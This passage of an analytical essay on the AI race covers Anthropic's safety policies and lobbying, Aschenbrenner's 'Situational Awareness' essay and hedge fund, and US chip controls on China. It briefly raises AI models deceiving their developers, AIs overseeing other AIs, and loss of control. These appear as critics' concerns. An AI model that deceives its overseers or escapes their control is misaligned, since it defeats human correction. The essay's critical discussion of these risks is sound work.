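Some of Anthropic's work supports its founding rationale. Ngo praises its early research on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, and a paper on whether language models know what they know. To meet its own ASL-3 standard, Anthropic built filters that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Some other companies have since built similar filters.

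*Core views* also defends RLHF as real safety research. Anthropic argued that later methods had depended on it, including Constitutional AI, in which a model's feedback replaces much of the human feedback.

Ngo, by contrast, thinks Anthropic handed more and more of the checking of AIs to other AIs instead of developing the methods RLHF was meant to lead to. He doubts it can now reliably tell whether its models are deceiving it. He also worries about its efforts to automate alignment research, because a model that can do that can probably do capabilities research too.

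The need for frontier models depends on the kind of safety research. Early interpretability work used small models, and in 2023 Anthropic reported more success with them than with large ones. But filters against weapons misuse are hard to test properly on a model too weak to help anyone build a weapon. A company that sells a model strong enough to help, though, is using those filters partly to protect the public from its own product.

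### What rivals and lawmakers copied

The evidence for a race to the top is better. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks broadly like Anthropic's within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so. California, New York and the European Union have since required frontier developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk. Governments might have asked for something similar anyway. The British government asked companies for such policies before its AI Safety Summit in late 2023, but Anthropic had already published a working example and had been lobbying British and American officials to use it.

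Critics question the quality of the policy that others copied. Oliver Habryka objected that the phrase "responsible scaling policy" presupposes that a company can scale responsibly and should continue by default. Siméon Campos, who works on AI risk management, thought most of the policy's good ideas were weaker versions of existing standards. If these critics are right, a company could adopt such a policy without slowing down.

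If rivals strengthened their safety commitments because Anthropic did, they may also follow it in weakening them. Williams and Freund fear that other companies will use the 2026 rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding the new reports. But the policy also says that if a competitor introduces a clearly better safeguard at a similar cost, Anthropic will make a "significant effort" to match it, though it won't necessarily delay a model to do so.

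### Regulation and Amodei's 2026 essays

A company that thinks it can't slow down alone ought to want a government to slow everyone down. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. In 2024 it declined to support SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. It objected to letting the state sue over inadequate safety plans before any harm had occurred, preferring to hold companies responsible afterwards. After amendments, Anthropic gave the bill weak support, but the governor vetoed it. Ellen considers Anthropic's lobbying harmful, especially since the bill's demands were light.

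Amodei argues in his defence that nobody knew enough to write good rules. He says Anthropic's experience with its own policy suggests that a company that fixes a list of requirements in advance may devote 95% of its compliance work to things that matter very little, and miss some of the biggest risks. Anthropic therefore backed laws, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, that made companies disclose their safety practices and report serious incidents.

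Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* describes dangers that include biological attacks, AI acting on its own and AI-powered tyranny. In 2026 he went further in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, arguing that the risks had become clear enough for binding rules and comparing frontier models to aircraft. Under his proposal, qualified outsiders would have to test any model above a certain level of computing power for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release. Anthropic published a legislative proposal along these lines and said it would spend substantial money supporting it.

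Earlier that year Williams and Freund had complained that Anthropic's lobbying fell short of what its own arguments implied. Amodei answers much of that complaint by asking for a power that governments could use against his own company. But he is not asking for a general slowdown. He says that tougher measures may be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI comes to resemble nuclear material more than aircraft, and that governments shouldn't act too early.

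In the same essay, he urges democracies to form a coalition that shares advanced chips among its members and denies them to adversaries. He thinks powerful AI is likely to become any nation's main source of military and economic power, as he had also suggested in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He writes that a country three years behind could be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War Marines.

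A government that took this comparison seriously would value winning far more than before. In the simple game described earlier, that can be enough to make a cautious player race. Amodei might answer that denying chips to rivals would give the coalition a longer lead and so more time to be careful. That works only if its members use the time to be careful, and competition among American companies could discourage them from doing so.

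### Would a leading Anthropic slow down?

The most ambitious defence of Anthropic is that it could get far enough ahead to stop and make its models safe, or lend its authority to a general pause. *Core views* allowed for this, saying that if safety turned out to be close to impossible, Anthropic's job would be to prove it and raise the alarm so that the world could halt dangerous development. *Have we already lost?* cites Anthropic's improved chances of gaining and keeping a lead as one reason for hope.

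Anthropic's current policy turns part of that hope into a commitment. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if all competitors with such models can make that argument and Anthropic can't.

These promises resemble the one in OpenAI's Charter and share its weakness, which is that they take effect very late. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or if AI research is speeding up dramatically, probably because AI is doing it. To illustrate the second test, Anthropic supposes that more computing power and better algorithms normally combine to produce a ninefold gain each year. Doubling that pace would fit two years of progress into one,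 for an 81-fold gain. By then a lead of a few months might be very valuable, and therefore hard to give up.

Anthropic also judges for itself whether it has a lead, and it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it does. The promise to match careful competitors requires strong evidence that every one of them meets the standard. If there were five, each with an independent 80% chance of meeting it, the chance that all five did would be only about a third. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances too, but that is a statement of intent.

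Since November, Anthropic has also had to consider shareholders. According to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026), an Associated Press report, the company offered 980 million shares at $83 each, or about $81 billion in stock, and became the first major AI lab to trade on the stock market. Its market value was roughly $1.75 trillion at the end of the first day. If a voluntary pause reduced that value by a tenth, investors would lose about $175 billion, more than twice what the offering raised.

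The Long-Term Benefit Trust exists to help Anthropic resist that kind of pressure. Ellen has little faith in it, because the directors it had chosen by 2025, such as Reed Hastings of Netflix, were known for growing technology companies. In April 2026 Anthropic gave the trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers.

The community that might have held Anthropic to its promises has also become less independent of it. *Have we already lost?* gives this as one reason for its greater pessimism after 2024, saying that the community had largely gone "all-in" on the company. People who own Anthropic shares, work there or depend on its researchers have a lot to lose by demanding that it stop.

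## The essay "Situational Awareness" and its effects

Leopold Aschenbrenner may have sped up the race by writing a 165-page essay, *Situational Awareness* (2024), while most others who may have done so built AI or paid for it. The essay argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, that superintelligence would follow within a few years, and that the American government would take charge of building it.

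Aschenbrenner came from the AI safety community. According to a Fortune profile (2025), he was born in Germany, entered Columbia University at 15, co-founded its effective altruism chapter and graduated top of his class at 19. He then worked for Sam Bankman-Fried's charity, the FTX Future Fund, until FTX collapsed in November 2022. In 2023 he joined OpenAI's "superalignment" team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, which studied how to control AI much smarter than people.

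OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in April 2024 for leaking internal information. He said that he had only shared a planning document with three outside researchers, that this was normal at the company, and that he was really fired for a memo calling its security "egregiously insufficient". OpenAI denied this. In June 2024 he published the essay, dedicated it to Sutskever, and thanked Leike and Holden Karnofsky, among others, for formative discussions.

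Before "Situational Awareness", Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a shorter essay in 2023 for the effective altruism movement, complaining that hardly anyone was seriously trying to solve alignment. He counted about 300 alignment researchers against at least 100,000 people working on machine learning. About seven of OpenAI's 400 staff were working on how to align superhuman systems. He expected RLHF to fail once models did work that people couldn't judge. Still, he was optimistic, because he thought alignment was an ordinary machine-learning problem that the best researchers could solve with a billion-dollar effort like the American programme for Covid vaccines.

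One reader replied that this optimism was dangerous because companies that believe alignment is solvable have less reason to stop. The reader thought the community was too hopeful about aligning AI and not hopeful enough about halting it. In 2024, Aschenbrenner was still optimistic about alignment and pessimistic about halting AI, and he added that the United States was in a contest with China.

### The extrapolation to 2027

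In the first chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, Aschenbrenner measures growth in orders of magnitude, or tenfold increases. He estimates that the computing power used to train leading models grows by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, each year. Better algorithms, which get the same performance from less computation, add another half. Together, they increase "effective compute" about tenfold a year.

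He then compares two four-year periods. OpenAI used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much computation to train GPT-4 as GPT-2, and better algorithms multiplied the effect by another 10 to 100. Effective compute therefore grew between 30,000-fold and a millionfold. He says models went from the level of a preschooler to that of a smart high-school student over that period. He expects effective compute to grow about 100,000-fold again by the end of 2027, and he argues that a second jump of the same size would produce AI that could do the work of an AI researcher.

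But tenfold growth for four years comes to 10,000, not 100,000. His estimates for the separate ingredients allow a wide range of totals:

| Growth from GPT-4 to the end of 2027 | Computing power | Algorithms | Effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Slow algorithmic progress** | 100x | 10x | 1,000x |
| **His yearly rates** | 100x | 100x | 10,000x |
| **A $100 billion computing cluster** | 1,000x | 100x | 100,000x |
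| **The cluster and fast algorithmic progress** | 1,000x | 1,000x | 1,000,000x |

A 100,000-fold increase requires someone to build a cluster costing $100 billion or more, which he considered plausible but less likely than one costing tens of billions. A 10,000-fold increase would be smaller than even the lowest estimate of the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. But at a growth rate of tenfold a year, developers would make up the difference by the end of 2028, which would delay his timeline by only a year.

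It is harder to check how much ability the extra computation will add. Nobody can prove that the next 100,000-fold increase will add as much as the last one, and Aschenbrenner admits that his comparison with schoolchildren is highly imperfect. He also expects further gains from "unhobbling", his term for finding ways to use abilities a model already has. His examples include step-by-step reasoning and RLHF. Alignment researchers developed RLHF, so one of their own methods became part of the case for expecting AGI soon.

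### From AGI to a government project

Once AI can do AI research, companies could run hundreds of millions of copies of it. Aschenbrenner expected these copies to fit a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade's progress multiplies effective compute by 100,000. This "intelligence explosion" would quickly take AI from human level to superintelligence.

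In a later chapter, *The Project*, Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of even a few months could be decisive in a war, and that superintelligence will probably make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s. He thinks China still has a chance of winning the AI race, partly because American companies guard their secrets so badly that Chinese spies could steal them.

"Situational Awareness" predicted that officials in Washington would become frightened around 2026 or 2027. By 2027 or 2028, the leading companies would merge, more or less voluntarily, into a national effort it called the Project. Congress would spend trillions of dollars on chips and electricity, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site.

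Aschenbrenner therefore accepted all four claims in the inevitability premise, with China as the rival that would go ahead if the United States held back. He also went further than Altman had in 2015 by treating a political decision as inevitable along with the technology, although governments can decline to start a project whatever the trend in computing power.

### What he predicted and what he wanted

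Aschenbrenner wrote that his "main claim is not normative, but descriptive". Yet in the same chapter he called the Project the "only sane" option and explained at length why the country would need it. He thought that no chief executive should command a weapon as powerful as superintelligence, that private companies couldn't protect it from foreign spies, and that commercial pressure might push them to race through the intelligence explosion. He believed a government with a clear lead could "spend some of our lead" on safety, and then stop dangerous states and terrorists from building their own superintelligence.

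Aschenbrenner both predicts the Project and recommends it, but it could happen and be a disaster, or it could be a good idea that Washington never adopts. Mixing the prediction with the recommendation makes the recommendation more persuasive than it deserves to be, because a reader who thinks the Project is coming anyway has little reason to compare it with alternatives.

That summer, a critic in the effective altruism movement pointed out that Aschenbrenner had dismissed the main alternative, a pause in AI development, in a few words. The critic also thought he was reasoning in a circle, using the contest with China to argue that America couldn't pause, and the impossibility of pausing to argue that it had to win the contest.

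### Securitising a nation or all of humanity

The same critic made the broader charge that Aschenbrenner's description of a dangerous world was making that world more likely. The argument relies on the theory of securitisation, which holds that what counts as a threat depends on whether an audience accepts someone's warning.

The critic illustrates the theory with two neighbouring countries. If one builds a coal plant near the border and the pollution kills ten people a year in the other, nobody expects the other to bomb the plant. If the first country instead fires a missile that kills five, bombing the launch site becomes a serious option. The responses differ, even though the pollution kills more people, because people have learned to regard missiles, but not smoke, as a security threat.

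Nathan Sears, a political scientist, applied this theory to dangers facing everyone. In his 2023 doctoral thesis he examined ten cases, including nuclear weapons, biological weapons, the ozone hole and climate change. In each, people tried to persuade the great powers that all of humanity was in danger and needed extraordinary protection. They often had to compete with people who said the nation was in danger.

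Warnings about a threat to humanity may lead a government to accept mutual restraint and inspections, while warnings about a threat to the nation usually lead it to seek military strength and an advantage over rivals. Sears found that when concern for the nation prevailed, states generally failed to deal with the shared danger. They had more success with the ozone hole and, to some extent, biological weapons.

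The critic saw Aschenbrenner's essay as a clear example of the national version. The essay uses the phrase "national security" 31 times and the word "humanity" six times. Three of its seven uses of "existential" refer to a race with China, and only one clearly refers to the danger AGI poses to humanity. These word counts are weak evidence by themselves, since anyone writing for defence officials would use their vocabulary, and Aschenbrenner devoted a chapter to the danger of losing control. But he also wrote that the scenario that worried him most was an adversary stealing an automated AI researcher just before the intelligence explosion.

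Sears's cases can't show how much the language mattered. States may talk about national security because their interests already conflict, in which case a different essay would have changed little. The critic makes stronger arguments about what a government would do after accepting Aschenbrenner's view.

Aschenbrenner hoped the United States would use its lead to work on safety. But a government that has just spent trillions of dollars to get ahead, believing the nation's survival depends on it, will find it hard to slow down. American scientists kept working on the atomic bomb after the German project had failed, and during the Cold War American officials believed in a "missile gap" that didn't exist.

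If superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent, as Aschenbrenner suggested, a nuclear power that saw a rival getting close to building it would have a reason to attack first. Katzke and Futerman's case for mutual restraint depends partly on this danger.

The critic's most original argument uses Aschenbrenner's own figures against him. If AGI is so expensive that only a huge government effort can produce it, very few states could build it, and none would try unless officials saw it as a matter of survival. Without that belief, AGI might be much further away, and each state would give up little by agreeing not to build it. The argument is weaker if private companies can pay for AGI themselves, as they have been trying to do.

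Under the simple race model described earlier, Aschenbrenner gave American officials two reasons to race. He told them that China was unlikely to hold back and that the winner's prize would be enormous. He also warned that failure to control superintelligence could be catastrophic, but this was a reason not to race only for officials who believed it.

### Other objections

Some readers accepted Aschenbrenner's timelines but still disliked the essay. One, who was planning his life around similar forecasts, objected to how it flattered its audience. It told them that a small group of brilliant people already understood the future, that early believers could become rich, and that the most admired people would one day work on the Project. He also noticed a burst of praise on launch day that looked coordinated, and suspected that Aschenbrenner was trying to make a story about the future come true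 by getting enough people to believe it.

Another commenter replied that these were factual claims and that anyone who thought them false should say why. That reply is fair about the timelines but weak on the Project, because whether the American government starts such a project depends partly on how many people in Washington expect it to.

In *AI Timelines and National Security*, an article for the legal and security publication Lawfare, Kannegieter (2024) objected that Aschenbrenner's technical case for AGI by 2027 rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. Aschenbrenner himself had acknowledged one of the biggest problems, that developers were running out of text to train on. Meta had trained its Llama 3 model on more than 15 trillion tokens, or fragments of words, and a widely used archive of the internet contained about 30 trillion after simple removal of duplicates. Developers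 can reuse the same text, but he cited research in which the benefit fell rapidly towards nothing after 16 repetitions.

Leopold Aschenbrenner expected researchers to find a way round the shortage of training data, partly because people at the AI companies told him they would. He argued that a person can learn a lot from one difficult textbook by thinking about it, so a model should be able to learn more from less data. The argument was reasonable, but it gave no basis for predicting when anyone would succeed, and a delay of even two or three years would have made a forecast for 2027 wrong.

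### Aschenbrenner's case for speaking openly

Aschenbrenner's best defence is that the race had started before his essay. In an interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, released the same day as the essay, he said that an "extraordinary techno-capital acceleration" had been under way since ChatGPT. He pointed out that Nvidia, which makes most of the chips for training AI, had reported its first blockbuster results a year earlier, and its shares had jumped 25%. Investors clearly already knew that AI could make money.

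In *The Project* he also compared AI with Covid. In late February 2020 he could see that a plague was coming, but almost nobody in power took it seriously. "All I could do was buy masks and short the market," he wrote. Within weeks the country had shut down and Congress had approved trillions of dollars. He expected governments to react to AGI in the same late and clumsy way, though a warning years in advance might help them do better.

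There is also a democratic argument for publishing the essay. By Aschenbrenner's count, only a few hundred people, mostly in San Francisco, understood what was coming, and a handful of chief executives would make the decisions. If he was right, staying silent would have left voters and their representatives out of the most important choice of the century.

Aschenbrenner likened his circle to the physicist Leo Szilard, whose experience suggests that anyone who alerts a powerful state to a weapon should expect to lose control of the response. Szilard correctly warned early on that an atomic bomb was possible, and he drafted Einstein's 1939 letter to President Roosevelt. He urged the government to act because he feared a German bomb, but he later failed to control what it did with an American one.

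Aschenbrenner could have warned officials that superintelligence threatened everyone, including them, without urging them to win the race, though he might have reached fewer of them. The critic quotes a scholar's view that Aschenbrenner had to choose between a large effect and a good one, and chose the large one.

### Readers in government and finance

The essay quickly reached readers outside the forums where most writing on AI safety appears. Within weeks, Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) summarised it for a general audience, warning that it relied on a lot of speculation but calling it a useful synthesis of what senior people in Silicon Valley were saying to one another. Donald Trump's daughter Ivanka praised it on social media that September. According to Fortune, founders, investors, policymakers and national security officials urgently passed it around.

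Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who had overlapped with Aschenbrenner at OpenAI, told Fortune he had expected just another long essay about AI. After reading it, he thought some general would see it and demand action. He worried that the essay had reached Washington as people who wanted to speed up AI were gaining influence there, and that they could use it whether or not Aschenbrenner agreed with them.

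Some later writers did build on the essay. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a long paper on how the United States might run such an effort securely, links to it, to Ivanka Trump's post, and to the 2024 report in which a congressional commission called for an AGI "Manhattan Project". That report came out five months after the essay, so the essay could have influenced it. But Aschenbrenner was not the first to compare AI with the atomic bomb, and Altman had proposed "a Manhattan Project for AI" nine years earlier.

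These reports show that influential people read the essay, but they don't link it to a particular government decision. An expert on AI governance told Fortune that the essay's ideas were "already common wisdom inside frontier AI labs", and that Aschenbrenner's achievement was packaging them well. Other people would probably have brought the same ideas to Washington eventually, but few of them could have written something that both officials and hedge-fund managers wanted to read.

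Many people in the AI safety community felt Leopold Aschenbrenner had turned their warnings into a sales pitch. A former effective altruism strategist told Fortune that people in the movement were annoyed with him for promoting a story about a race to AGI that "becomes a self-fulfilling prophecy". Others in the AI safety community agreed with most of his predictions and were glad he had found a larger audience.

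### The Situational Awareness fund

Aschenbrenner launched an investment fund of the same name at the same time as the essay. Its early backers were prominent figures in Silicon Valley, including the investor Nat Friedman and the brothers Patrick and John Collison, who founded the payments company Stripe. The fund's director of research was Carl Shulman, who helped develop the 2013 model that predicted more danger when more teams join a race.

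The fund bought shares in companies that would profit from building AI, such as chipmakers and electricity suppliers. It also sold short, or bet against, companies whose software AI might replace, such as Salesforce, according to The Free Press. By October 2025 it managed more than $1.5 billion. By the summer of 2026 it had grown to $45 billion, Fortune (2026) reported, and had borrowed three to four dollars for every dollar of its own capital.

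AI stocks fell sharply that July, and the fund's banks demanded more collateral. The fund came close to collapse and had to sell much of its portfolio of public shares to Citadel, a larger hedge fund. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* reports that the fund lost 65% in the third quarter but was still up 88.5% after fees for the year to the end of September. If both figures are right, the fund must have multiplied its investors' money by about 5.4 in the first half of the year (1.885 ÷ 0.35).

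The fund's present size is uncertain. A 65% loss on $45 billion would leave about $16 billion, before counting any deposits or withdrawals. The fund disclosed holdings worth only $1.58 billion in its American filing for the end of September, according to 晓静's (2026) report for Tencent's news site, *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信*. But such filings leave out private companies and shares listed abroad (Fortune, 2026).

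The fund's biggest private investment was Anthropic, which has since gone public. Its other bets include Bloom Energy, the memory-chip makers SK Hynix, Kioxia and SanDisk, and Fluidstack, which supplies computing power. After Anthropic's share sale, about 70% of the portfolio was in public companies and 30% in private ones. *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the fund has stopped borrowing, suspended short selling and closed to new money for now.

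The essay helped Aschenbrenner raise money for his fund. Graham Duncan, an experienced investor who put his own money into the fund and now advises it, told Fortune that he had found the essay provocative. One anecdote suggests that Aschenbrenner also influenced other people's investments. When the Chinese company DeepSeek alarmed the market in January 2025, a large technology fund reportedly kept its shares after an analyst said, "Leopold says it's fine."

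It is much less clear that the essay or the fund brought AI companies money they wouldn't otherwise have had. The former strategist thought a fund this size was "meaningfully providing capital". But an investor who buys existing shares pays another shareholder, not the company. The company benefits only indirectly, because a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money later. Investments in private companies such as Anthropic are more likely to pay for new research, although Anthropic already had much larger backers when the fund invested in early 2025.

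The fund's later growth is also weak evidence of the essay's influence. It mainly shows that Aschenbrenner profited from a boom he had correctly predicted. A fivefold gain would have turned $1.5 billion into about $8 billion. The rest of the $45 billion must have come from new investors or from gains in late 2025, and anyone who invested that late could have been attracted by the fund's very high returns as well as by the essay.

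The fund has also given him a financial reason to keep predicting one. His friend Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, sees it as a way for him to be taken seriously in finance by risking his own money. Both can be true, but readers of his forecasts since 2024 have had to keep in mind that he gets richer if other investors believe them.

### The predictions in late 2026

Aschenbrenner's technical forecasts have held up well. He expected machines to outpace many college graduates by 2025 or 2026 and to beat people with doctorates at raw problem-solving, and they have. He also expected effective compute to grow about tenfold a year. In a letter to his investors on 24 November 2026, he estimated that it had, with hardware and algorithms each contributing about threefold, according to the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网, *巨亏65%后，“AI股神”发167页信押注2028超级智能与万亿AI收入*, 2026). His estimate isn't an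 independent check, but technology companies' enormous spending on data centres is consistent with it.

"Situational Awareness" was slightly early on revenue. It predicted that AI would bring big technology companies more than $100 billion a year by about 2026. In March this still looked like its clearest miss to one reviewer. By October Anthropic alone had revenue at a yearly rate of $81 billion, according to the letter, and Anthropic and OpenAI together had probably passed $100 billion. The essay was more clearly wrong in predicting that models anyone can download would fall far behind. The best of these, many from Chinese companies, trail the leading models by only months.

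Aschenbrenner's forecast that AI would do the work of an AI researcher by 2027 has a year left. 晓静 reports that METR used Anthropic's internal data to estimate that by October the company's models were improving at well-defined tasks 1.9 times as fast as before, mostly because AI was helping with the research. Aschenbrenner puts the speed-up in algorithmic progress at two to three times, while the intelligence explosion in his essay requires about ten times. The feedback he described has therefore begun, but it is much weaker than he predicted.

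In the same letter he forecast that Claude would fully automate half of Anthropic's research and development by June 2027 and 95% by November, with superintelligence in 2028. He conceded that he had assumed the curve behind the Claude forecast rather than fitting it to data.

Aschenbrenner's political forecasts have done less well so far. Chinese companies are more competitive than they seemed in 2024, but people still disagree about whether Beijing is making an all-out attempt to build AGI. The American companies haven't merged into a national project, and Anthropic has just gone public instead. Aschenbrenner expected the government to start the Project by 2028. If it does, his forecast and his critic's warning will both look right, and historians will have to work out whether officials acted because of the technology or because people like Aschenbrenner had told them they would.

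## AGI forecasts and the US race with China

In 2017, seven years before Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, Sam Altman tried to get billions of dollars for OpenAI from the US government, according to the *New Yorker*. He told intelligence officials that China had already started an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that the company needed the money to keep pace. Kanchwala (2026), in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, writes that intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project, and one official came to regard the claim as a "sales pitch".

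That year China's State Council, its cabinet, published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, so Altman may have been exaggerating a real plan. He also needed money, because OpenAI's founders were working out how to pay for thousands more graphics chips. Nobody has shown that the officials believed him or that any policy changed as a result.

### Who told Washington it was in a race

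*When the Chips Are Down* (Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Yi-Ling Liu, Shakeel Hashim and Coleman Snell, 2026) traces how the technology industry used the idea of a race with China to argue for export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. It compares what companies, investors and foundations said in public with the policies they wanted and their ties to government, using evidence including newspaper advertisements, testimony to Congress, lobbying papers, contracts, donations and people's careers. Liu drew on the paper for Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*.

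This method can show who promoted the idea and what they stood to gain, but not that a particular official would have acted differently without them.

The article discusses Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving. The foundation is the main funder of Transformer, which published the article and which Hashim edits. It also supports the Tarbell Center, where Liu is a resident journalist. Liu disclosed the funding, and the article isn't flattering to the foundation. But Silicon Valley gets the blame in the headline, while some of the most specific evidence about chip controls concerns people who had studied catastrophic risk.

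Many of those who promoted the race had reasons unrelated to AGI. In 2018, while answering senators' questions about a privacy scandal at Facebook, Mark Zuckerberg warned that restricting technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese companies get ahead. Defence contractors can profit from a race over drones and battlefield software whether or not AGI arrives. Alexandr Wang, the head of Scale AI, a data company that won a $249 million defence contract in 2022, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Palantir, whose chief executive also said that America had to dominate AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion.

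Some safety researchers warned early on against talk of an AI race. In *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018), Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that the race narrative could encourage developers to cut corners on safety and make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh therefore held a firm view on the subject long before he worked on the 2026 paper. Dario Amodei gave a similar warning in 2017, saying that a race between the United States and China could "create the perfect storm for safety catastrophes to happen".

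### The chip controls of October 2022

In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, told Congress that America wasn't ready to compete with China. It asked for a fivefold increase in Pentagon spending on AI, closer ties between the military and AI companies, and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.

On 7 October 2022 the Biden administration announced controls that stopped American firms such as Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to China. The controls also covered chipmaking equipment, which China needed to make comparable chips itself. *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the policy a landmark in US-China relations.

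People on the edges of the AI safety community helped bring this about. Transformer cites a *WIRED* report that traced the key work to several people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank funded by Open Philanthropy, and at the White House science office. One was Jason Matheny, who had researched existential risk at Nick Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford before working on the 2021 commission. Two others, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, became White House technology advisers.

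The technology analyst Paul Triolo goes further in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, claiming that former CSET officials drove the policy and heavily influenced Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser. He traces the idea behind the policy to "compute governance", the proposal that governments could control AI by controlling the chips it needs. AI safety researchers first discussed this as a way to keep dangerous AI from anyone who might misuse it. By Triolo's account, they and their allies in Washington narrowed the target to China in 2021 and 2022.

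The careers show that people moved between safety-funded institutions and government, and if *WIRED* is right about who did the work, some of them also influenced the policy. But this doesn't show that they acted because they expected AGI soon, since people who study catastrophic risk can also have ordinary views about Chinese military power.

The timing also counts against AGI as the main reason for the controls. They came out a month before ChatGPT, and Transformer says key officials became increasingly concerned about AGI after ChatGPT. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* quotes Sullivan arguing publicly in September 2022 that the United States needed "as large a lead as possible" in technologies that multiply a country's strength. He named AI alongside microelectronics and quantum computing.

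There was also a good military argument for denying China AI chips that didn't depend on AGI. CSIS's *Blocking China's Access to AI Chips Matters to U.S. National Security* starts with Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to speed up the use of AI. In 2017 the general in charge said that the Pentagon should not buy another weapons system without AI. His team had found that the military's existing computers were completely unsuited to running it. An official who had watched Maven struggle without the right chips could see why it would be useful to deny them to a rival.

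Both parties in Congress supported the controls, and Republicans wanted more, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025). So the United States would probably have restricted some chip exports to China even without the safety-linked officials. Those officials may have changed what the controls targeted, because they understood earlier than most people in Washington that computing power was the easiest ingredient of AI to restrict.

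Open Philanthropy also funded the Horizon Fellowship, which placed people with AI expertise in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks during Biden's presidency. This gave the community access to officials, but it isn't evidence that fellows changed any decisions.

### AGI enters the argument

After ChatGPT's release, three ideas long familiar to AI safety researchers became popular in Washington: that AGI might arrive soon, that it might arrive suddenly, and that whoever built it first might gain a decisive strategic advantage. Together with the existing rivalry, they implied that the United States had to stop China from building AGI first.

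The best-known evidence that senior officials thought this way comes from two Axios reporters, who wrote in January 2025 that their private conversations with Biden's top officials always "came back to China". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes more of the passage, in which the officials also worried about ethics, misinformation and lost jobs, but made every move to keep China from "beating us to the AI punch". The passage is the reporters' summary, and the phrase is about AI, not AGI. Sullivan came closer to the stronger idea when he told The Wire China that frontier AI would bring military and intelligence advantages that America should never surrender.

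Amodei proposed the most attractive version of the strategy in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in late 2024. He called for an "entente", an alliance of democracies that would develop AI quickly while denying its rivals chips and chipmaking equipment. The allies would gain a military advantage from AI and offer other countries a share of its economic benefits in return for supporting democracy. He hoped that even the worst adversaries would eventually be better off accepting the offer than holding out.

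He credited the idea to a draft from RAND, which Matheny ran by then and Open Philanthropy also funded. The essay appeared two years after the first chip controls, so it can't have inspired them. It more closely matches the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which the Biden administration published in January 2025. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) describes how the framework sorted countries into three tiers, gave eighteen close allies preferential access, and for the first time put the weights of the most advanced closed models under export control. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone who has them can run the model.

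The resemblance still doesn't show that Amodei influenced the framework. Officials usually take more than a few months to write a rule this complicated, and they could have heard the same ideas from RAND or reached them by extending the controls they already had. The Trump administration rescinded the framework that May.

Triolo thinks Amodei has abandoned his 2017 warning, although the risks he described have become more pressing. Amodei could reply that Chinese companies had come much closer to the frontier by 2024. If he thought the race was now unavoidable, trying to win it by a wide margin might have seemed the safest course left. But this reasoning, like Altman's case for OpenAI in 2015, treats the rival's behaviour as fixed, when an entente meant to put China at a permanent disadvantage gives China a reason to race.

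### The call for an AGI "Manhattan Project"

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made it its top recommendation that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI.

Martina and Tong (2024) reported for Reuters that the commission had offered no specific investment strategy. Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and senior adviser to Palantir's chief executive, told them that "China is racing towards AGI" and that countries that are first to exploit rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power.

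Another commissioner, Michael Kuiken, said in Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that AGI "seems to be the direction that everyone is headed", so it was critical for the United States to get there first. He expected the government to proceed through contracts with AI companies but left the details to the executive branch. His reasoning is close to a plain statement of the inevitability premise, and it came from a government adviser instead of a founder.

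Some people in the AI safety community blamed themselves. In the discussion under *US government commission pushes Manhattan Project-style AI*, one commenter who had spent the day crying wrote that "we contributed to this", because many important people had read Aschenbrenner's essay. Another thought that Ivanka Trump's post about the essay might matter more than the commission's recommendation. According to *America's Superintelligence Project*, people in Silicon Valley had discussed such a project for years before Aschenbrenner made the idea mainstream. The commissioners could have got the idea from any of them, or from Palantir.

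The recommendation has had little visible effect so far. Congress hasn't created the project, and the commission has since emphasised other things. In August 2026 Kuiken, by then its vice chair, called a national data strategy "our most important recommendation", according to a Reuters story relayed by 观察者网's *刚访华不久，美国会机构就嚷嚷* (2026). USCC's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026), published on 18 November, has two chapters on China's technological ambitions, neither with AGI in its title. One covers data and the other covers China's attempt to control every layer of AI, from silicon wafers to model weights.

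### A race without AGI

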